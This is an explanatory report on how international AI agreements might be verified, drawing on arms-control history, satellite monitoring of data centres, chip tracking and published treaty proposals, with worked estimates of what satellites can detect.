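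Commercial satellite images were similarly limited after Ukraine attacked Russian airfields on 1 June 2025. They showed burnt-out bombers, which analysts could compare with Ukraine's claim to have hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine's security service also said that some drones had lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. Analysts could not check that claim from the images, because the damage would look the same whether a person or AI steered the drone.

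Other evidence can help a little in judging whether a drone steers itself. A drone trailing an optical fibre probably has a human operator, since such cables are used to carry an operator's signals. A drone that hits a moving vehicle under heavy radio jamming is more likely to be steering itself, but a person may have chosen the vehicle before the signal failed, leaving the software only to follow it.

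### Monitoring that exposes too much

To find out what another state's software does, a government would normally need access to the software or the machines that run it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom allow that kind of access. In their model, one state could secretly build up its arms while another watches it. They can agree that the first will not arm in return for concessions, but the agreement lasts only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

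[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, which a cheater loses if caught. G is the gain from having the new arms, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose, with made-up values, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring must have at least a one in three chance of detecting cheating. If λ doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance rises to 87.5 per cent. Software may be closer to the second case, because a state could copy a finished model into thousands of weapons very quickly.

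Closer monitoring makes cheating easier to catch, but it also shows inspectors things unrelated to the agreement, which their government could use in an attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating would expose a state to attack, no agreement is possible.

Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

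The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without inspections, because shipyards took years to build one and spies could easily watch the work. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Like a battleship, a large AI data centre takes months or years to build, and outsiders can estimate its capacity. Checking a limit on its size would therefore expose little, but checking a limit on what its computers do could require access to customers' data and unreleased models. Limits on models are even harder to check, because outsiders have almost no chance of detecting a forbidden model by themselves, and an inspector who copied the file would have the model itself. Inspecting a weapon's software could show an enemy how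 to hide from it.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Misunderstanding also played a part in Iraq, because American officials mostly did not realise how much Saddam feared the inspections.

Negotiators can sometimes make inspections safer. In the 1980s the United States dropped its demand to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time. It instead proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of the others. Both governments then accepted inspections.

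### Why missiles could be counted from orbit

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute it mainly to a change in the missiles.

By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and took off from well-known sites above ground. Once the two looked different, American analysts could count silos in satellite images and treat each as one missile launcher. They still could not see how many warheads a missile carried.

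If better satellites made the difference, sharper images might one day do the same for AI data centres. If the silos did, sharper images will not be enough, because a military AI data centre needs no outdoor equipment that a civilian one lacks. The intelligence estimates that Vaynman and Volpe quote support their explanation, although the satellites still had to be good enough to show a silo.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors are then more likely to see other secrets.

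| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Example | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, with few obstacles to monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Many uses | Warships | Limits that states check through their own intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Few uses | Nuclear technology | Limits with intrusive inspections |
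| Hard to tell apart | Many uses | Drones, cyber weapons | Almost no limits |

Nuclear plants are the closest comparison to AI data centres. An American official observed in 1967 that intelligence could often locate them, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". States accepted inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. An AI data centre may hold the work of thousands of customers, including government departments, so inspecting one could reveal much more.

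Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join drones and cyber weapons in what they call the "dead zone", where both problems are severe, and they predict that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. That prediction goes beyond their data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but deliberately exclude technologies that only improve or support weapons, such as microprocessors. AI often belongs in that excluded group. The prediction is more convincing for models and for software inside weapons than for large data centres, because these are few and expensive, as nuclear plants are, and a state could limit their total computing capacity without asking what each one is for.

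They suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though states would then detect violations only after the damage. For autonomous weapons, even detection after the damage may be too much to expect, since outsiders had evidence of the attack in Libya but could not establish whether it was autonomous.

### Rules that outsiders could check

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a ban on all military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses. They argue that an agreement is more likely to succeed if the weapon has little military value, the rule is simple and few countries need to sign. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them.

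Their suggestions for verification include intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can observe, and limits on computing hardware. Photographs could show whether a drone meets a size limit, but the limit would also restrict drones flown by people. Hardware limits suit data centres better, though a state could divide its chips among small sites. Neither limit would do much about models that already exist, since running a model takes far less computing than training it.

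Rules about technical details can also become outdated. Before the First World War, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but during the war Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. A ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations could fail similarly, as better algorithms achieve more with fewer operations. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, whatever the laser's power. A ban on weapons designed to choose human targets would last just as well, but a photograph cannot show whether a weapon was designed for that purpose.

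Governments may not act on a violation even when they detect it. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends arms control as a proven way to reduce catastrophic risks, but acknowledges that decades of talks have produced no formal verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted that treaty partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Those powers are unlikely to be as relaxed about secret violations of an AI agreement.

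### Data centres and mobile weapons

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort.

A data centre stays in one place, so both sides could inspect it and install equipment to monitor it continuously. In one of the schemes that Harack and colleagues propose, network devices would record digital fingerprints of the data passing through them. A separate data centre that both sides had checked would later test whether the computations matched the fingerprints and followed the rules. It would report the result without showing either side the other's data.

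Weapons move around, and armed forces do not want rivals to know where they are. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could also help an enemy defeat it. Even after a successful inspection, the owner could install different software the next day. Harack and colleagues consider several ways around these problems:

- Inspectors could confirm that the AI has no physical means of firing the weapon. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting only the parts that control such functions. But a computer elsewhere could send the command to fire, as long as it stayed in contact with the weapon.
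- The owner could show that the computer on board is too weak for full autonomy. This would reveal the weapon's computing power, which an enemy might exploit.
- Both sides could watch an approved model being loaded in encrypted form, then check its fingerprint later, even in wreckage. The necessary hardware is not known to exist.
- The weapon could keep a sealed log for the owner to reveal after the fighting. Such a log might have settled the dispute over Libya, but long missions could produce too much data to store on board, and other states might not be willing to wait years for the answer.

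On-site monitoring of data centres is also unproven. Harack and colleagues estimate a crash programme could cover a small number of important sites in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. But they acknowledge it is not yet clear whether anyone can build the shared data centre their schemes depend on. The equipment would also cover only the sites where a state had agreed to install it.

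## What could satellite images do for an agreement on AI?

States have had rules for watching each other from orbit since the first treaties to limit nuclear weapons. Diplomats call a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools "national technical means". A government can use them without asking the other side or sending anyone onto its territory, which made them acceptable to the United States and the Soviet Union when the two did not yet accept inspections.

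### The promises of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), the two countries used satellites to check compliance with the Interim Agreement, without visiting the sites.

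Both agreements contain the same three promises. They stand in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library publishes, and in Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints:

- Each side uses its national technical means to check the other, within international law.
- Neither side interferes with the other's national technical means.
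- Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede the checking.

These articles do not mention satellites. The American government did not publicly admit that it had photographic spy satellites until 1978, but both sides knew what the phrase covered.

Under the Interim Agreement, the ban on concealment also does not require either side to change its current construction practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. The same wording in an AI agreement would let Amazon keep building its standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, because Amazon did not design them to fool satellites. The wording would forbid a state from piping a site's heat into a river to hide it, but the state could reply that river water is simply a cheap way to cool computers.

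Negotiators could avoid arguments about motive by listing what each side must leave in view. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, required each side, on request, to bring some of its truck- and train-based missiles into the open so that the other's satellites could photograph them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that commitments like those in START, including exchanges of data, would make satellites more useful for monitoring AI. For example, if owners had to declare what type of cooling they use, analysts would not repeat Epoch AI's fourfold error at Fairwater.

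These promises last only as long as the treaty does. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the treaty six months later. A state that left an AI agreement on the same terms could not build a large new data centre during the notice period, since construction usually takes 18 to 30 months, but it could switch existing data centres to forbidden work on the day it left.

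### How nuclear inspectors use commercial images

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, buys satellite images from private companies and uses them alongside inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, citing *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), reports that the agency compares the images with what states have told it about their nuclear activities and uses them to plan its visits. If an image shows an undeclared building, the agency can ask the state about it and then ask to go inside.

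The agency learns much less where it has no inspectors. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and the agency has since followed the country's nuclear sites mainly by satellite. It can report signs that a reactor is running, such as discharges of cooling water, but cannot confirm what is happening indoors. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged sites. Images showed the craters, but not what had happened to the enriched uranium.

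An AI agency could watch the biggest sites without being larger than the IAEA. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), while the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold nearly half of the world's AI compute. The agency would have far more sites to watch if it also had to cover small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents, though most of these data centres do ordinary computing.

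### Where four proposals put satellites

Researchers who have studied how to check an AI agreement all include satellites, but they disagree about how much to rely on them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the earliest of four detailed proposals, is the most hopeful. It describes ten methods, five of which a state can use without the other side's cooperation, and puts satellite and aerial observation first among those five. It predicts that machine learning will help sort the images, as it already does in nuclear monitoring. It also lists ways to evade the satellites, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water, and proposes combining several methods to compensate. It does not estimate how often any of the methods would succeed.

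Scher and Thiergart want states to track the chips themselves, and give three reasons.

1. **Small sites matter and are hard to find.** A state could split a training run among sites too small to attract notice, and many existing data centres could power one. The United States Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each generate tens of megawatts or more.
2. **Chips are what the agreement is about.** Most data centres hold no AI chips, so inspectors who started from buildings would spend much of their time in the wrong ones.
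3. **Chips come from few places.** Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so monitors could count the chips as they leave.

The third reason is the strongest for new chips, but it doesn't help locate chips that companies bought before the agreement. If the world's AI compute kept doubling every nine months, those older chips would make up only a quarter of it after 18 months, and tracking from the factory would cover the rest. If the agreement also restricted production, the older chips would remain most of the stock for years, and somebody would have to find them. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would begin with declarations and inspections, and they recommend watching data centres as well as chips.

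*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives satellites a minor role. It proposes six main "layers" of checking, each meant to be able to verify an agreement by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are on a separate list of 15 supplements, because a state could clearly get around them or because they cover too little of the problem. The report suggests using them mainly to pick suspicious sites for inspectors to visit.

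Satellites rank low partly because the report counts national intelligence as one of its six layers, and intelligence agencies run the sharpest satellites. But the report's reasoning about weak links also explains why satellites cannot verify an agreement on their own. A state that wants to cheat can use an undeclared data centre, or a declared one whose records it falsifies. It will choose whichever is less likely to get it caught, so even a perfect search for hidden buildings would achieve little if nobody checked the known ones.

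Harack and colleagues come closest to reconciling these views. They judge that satellites and spying cannot by themselves verify compliance with rules about AI, because outsiders have no reliable access to what a rival's computers are doing. But they consider these methods crucial for discouraging false declarations, since a state that leaves a site off its list has to worry that others will see it. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends images as one layer among several.

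### Proposed limits and the smallest visible site

Several proposals set limits on the size of data centres, which can be compared with what satellites can detect. Without deliberate concealment, satellite images can reveal sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in two proposals that measure size in operations per second: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign and research group. Each proposal sets a lower limit, above which an owner needs a licence, and a higher one that nobody may exceed.

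Converting them to H100-equivalents requires choosing a number format. An H100 can perform 0.989 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten's list does not give the format, so the table shows both.

| Proposal and type of limit | Operations per second | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | Can satellites find a site this size? |
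|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, ban | 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 51,000 | Yes, unless well hidden |
| Miotti, ban | 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 5,100 | Borderline |
| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ | 1,010 | 505 | No |
| Miotti, licence | 10¹⁷ | 101 | 51 | No |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | – | 16 | 16 | No |

Satellites can clearly check only one of the limits today, and they will lose that ability as chips become more efficient. They can find the cooling equipment of sites down to about 10 MW of computers. With today's B200 chips, a site at Aguirre's upper limit needs 42 to 84 MW, depending on the number format. According to Scher and Thiergart, the number of calculations a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same site would fit into 10 MW in three to four and a half years.

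Some limits apply to the total operations in a training run instead of the size of the site. A site just too small to notice could eventually exceed such a limit, so it matters how long that would take. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would do about 8.5 × 10²³ operations a day.

| Ban on training runs above | Proposed by | Time needed at the smallest visible site |
|---|---|---|
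| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti; Aguirre | 3.2 years |

Satellites alone could therefore support a ban at 10²⁷ for the next few years, as long as nobody combined several small sites. They could not support the two stricter bans.

Scher and colleagues do not expect them to. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft treaty would ban any group of connected chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents from operating outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

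Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s by working backwards from the training limit. At half speed, that many chips need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty would require approval and monitoring, but two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Few hobbyists own that many. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a limit this low would be hard to enforce. They consider it easy to find sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably fairly easy at 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

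National authorities would do most of the searching. Each government would have 120 days to find the larger groups of chips on its territory and bring them into declared facilities, using sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with technicians. It would then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Foreign inspectors would watch the process. Scher and colleagues recognise the main weakness, which is that a government could sabotage its own search.

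They also consider a staged version that would start with the sites satellites can detect most easily. States would declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30, then move on to smaller ones. A precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because outsiders could not reliably detect them. But a slower timetable would give a government more time to hide its smaller sites.

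### Checking declarations and directing inspectors

If an agreement relied on declarations, satellites would be well suited to checking them. If a state declared 50 MW at a site whose cooling suggested 150 MW, the threefold gap would be far larger than the usual error of a factor of 1.4, and the state would have to explain it or admit inspectors. New construction is even easier to check, because a large undeclared data centre would be visible for a year or more before it opened.

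The method works less well inside a very large declared site. In a data centre with 1 GW of IT power, a tenth of the capacity is 100 MW, enough to run B200 chips equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Nobody could tell from the cooling that the records left out a hall of that size. A state that wanted to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents might therefore find it easier to do so among a million others than in a mine or on the seabed.

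*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of having inspectors check buildings against their plans and visit during construction, to make sure no hidden rooms could hold undeclared computers. Satellite images would help time the visits by showing when a builder is about to close the roof.

Images can also help inspectors choose which sites to visit, since states accept only a small number of inspections. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a treaty allows 20 surprise inspections a year and a country has hidden one covert site among 5,000 industrial buildings. Twenty random visits would have a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it. If images, electricity records and tips from insiders narrowed the search to 100 buildings, the chance would rise to 20 per cent in the first year, and to 60 per cent after three years of visits to different buildings.

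*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a rule that would make such visits conclusive. States would register every advanced AI chip, and could keep data centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors who found thousands of chips in an unregistered warehouse would prove a violation without learning what the chips were computing.

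### Raising the cost of cheating

To avoid being spotted by satellites, a cheat would have to spread out its chips or bury them, and both cost more than building an ordinary data centre. The size of the extra cost is disputed. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical training run across 20 sites that costs 30 per cent more than it would at one site, and point out that a state intent on cheating could easily afford this.

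In the least efficient case Rahman simulated, a cheat would need about 670,000 H100-equivalents spread over many sites to match a training run on 100,000 at a single site. That is 60 per cent of the AI compute Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025, and a shortfall that large would be hard to explain to anyone counting chips. If spreading the run out took only 30 per cent more chips, the cheat would need 130,000, and satellite monitoring would have made cheating only a little harder.

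Hiding a data centre from satellites also involves more people. A builder who puts one under water has to hire one of the few companies that know how, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, and any of that company's employees could reveal it.

### Watching in order to threaten

Satellite images could also serve a strategy that needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would sabotage a state's AI project before letting it reach a decisive lead, starting with spying and covert interference and going as far as cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They call this threat of sabotage "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,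 and think it should discourage any state from racing for dominance. They also advise building data centres far from cities.

The threat works only if each state knows roughly how far the others have got. Large, immobile data centres help, since a rival can see them being built and knows where to strike. But critics, including the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, object that spies could miss a decisive advance, particularly one from better algorithms, or mistake ordinary progress for an attempt to race ahead and so prompt a needless attack.

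The evidence from data centres supports this objection. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 left no reported outside sign, so a rival who relied on images would not have known that the most advanced training had stopped or that it had begun again. A nuclear attack, by contrast, is unmistakable, and early-warning satellites can detect missile launches. A state that planned to strike based on satellite images would have to time its attack by the size of the buildings, which changes slowly and is a poor guide to the models inside.

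Scher and colleagues would build the same threat into an agreement. Their treaty would gather chips into declared facilities, partly so that others could disable them more easily if a state broke the agreement. Inspectors in those facilities would make a mistaken attack less likely. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring sites to be far from cities because they believe an attacker could shut down a data centre without killing many people nearby.

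### Who controls the images

Governments with their own satellites can check each other regardless of what private companies do. Everyone else, including the public, researchers and most smaller states, depends on a few sellers of satellite images, and several of the largest are American.

American companies need a government licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can order them to limit what they collect or sell for national security. In 2001 it instead bought exclusive rights to one company's sharp images of Afghanistan during the first weeks of the war. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel that were sharper than those on sale elsewhere. Until 2020 this meant a limit of 2 metres per pixel. At that resolution, a cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across spans fewer than three pixels, and the small fans on a chiller are invisible.

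Access can also end suddenly. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the American government had paid for, then restored it soon afterwards. In 2026, during the war with Iran, Planet delayed its images of the region and then stopped their general release after a request from the American government. Outsiders would have struggled to follow a data centre in the Gulf in those weeks.

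An agreement between the United States and China could survive such a gap, since both have their own spy satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that weaker states could trust one rival to expose the other's violations. That would not help them if both rivals preferred to overlook a violation, or if the accused state was an ally of the only state with pictures. An agency that bought images from European and Asian companies as well as American ones would be harder to cut off. The parties could also promise not to restrict commercial images of declared sites. This would extend the 1972 promise, which covered each other's satellites, to private ones.

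### Locations as targets

A register of data centres would also give attackers a list of targets. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. No agreement had obliged Amazon to declare those sites, so withholding locations is weak protection against a state. Publishing them would help an armed group that has drones but no satellites more than it would help a state.

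Cold War practice partly answers the worry that declaring data centres would expose them to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, although each could have used the information to aim its missiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites this to argue that the danger need not prevent declarations, and adds that states could shield their data centres and threaten to retaliate. Under START, the two sides kept the coordinates and site diagrams secret from everyone else. The same rule would also keep an AI register away from armed groups.

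Armed forces may still refuse to reveal where their chips are. Harack and colleagues propose research into small data centres in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. Monitoring equipment sealed inside would report whether the chips were being used within the rules, but not where they were. Satellites could not check such a scheme, so verification would depend entirely on the seals and on a complete count of the containers.

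### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks are the closest of the four to verification, but none of the four is a limit on the size or number of data centres, which satellites could help to check.
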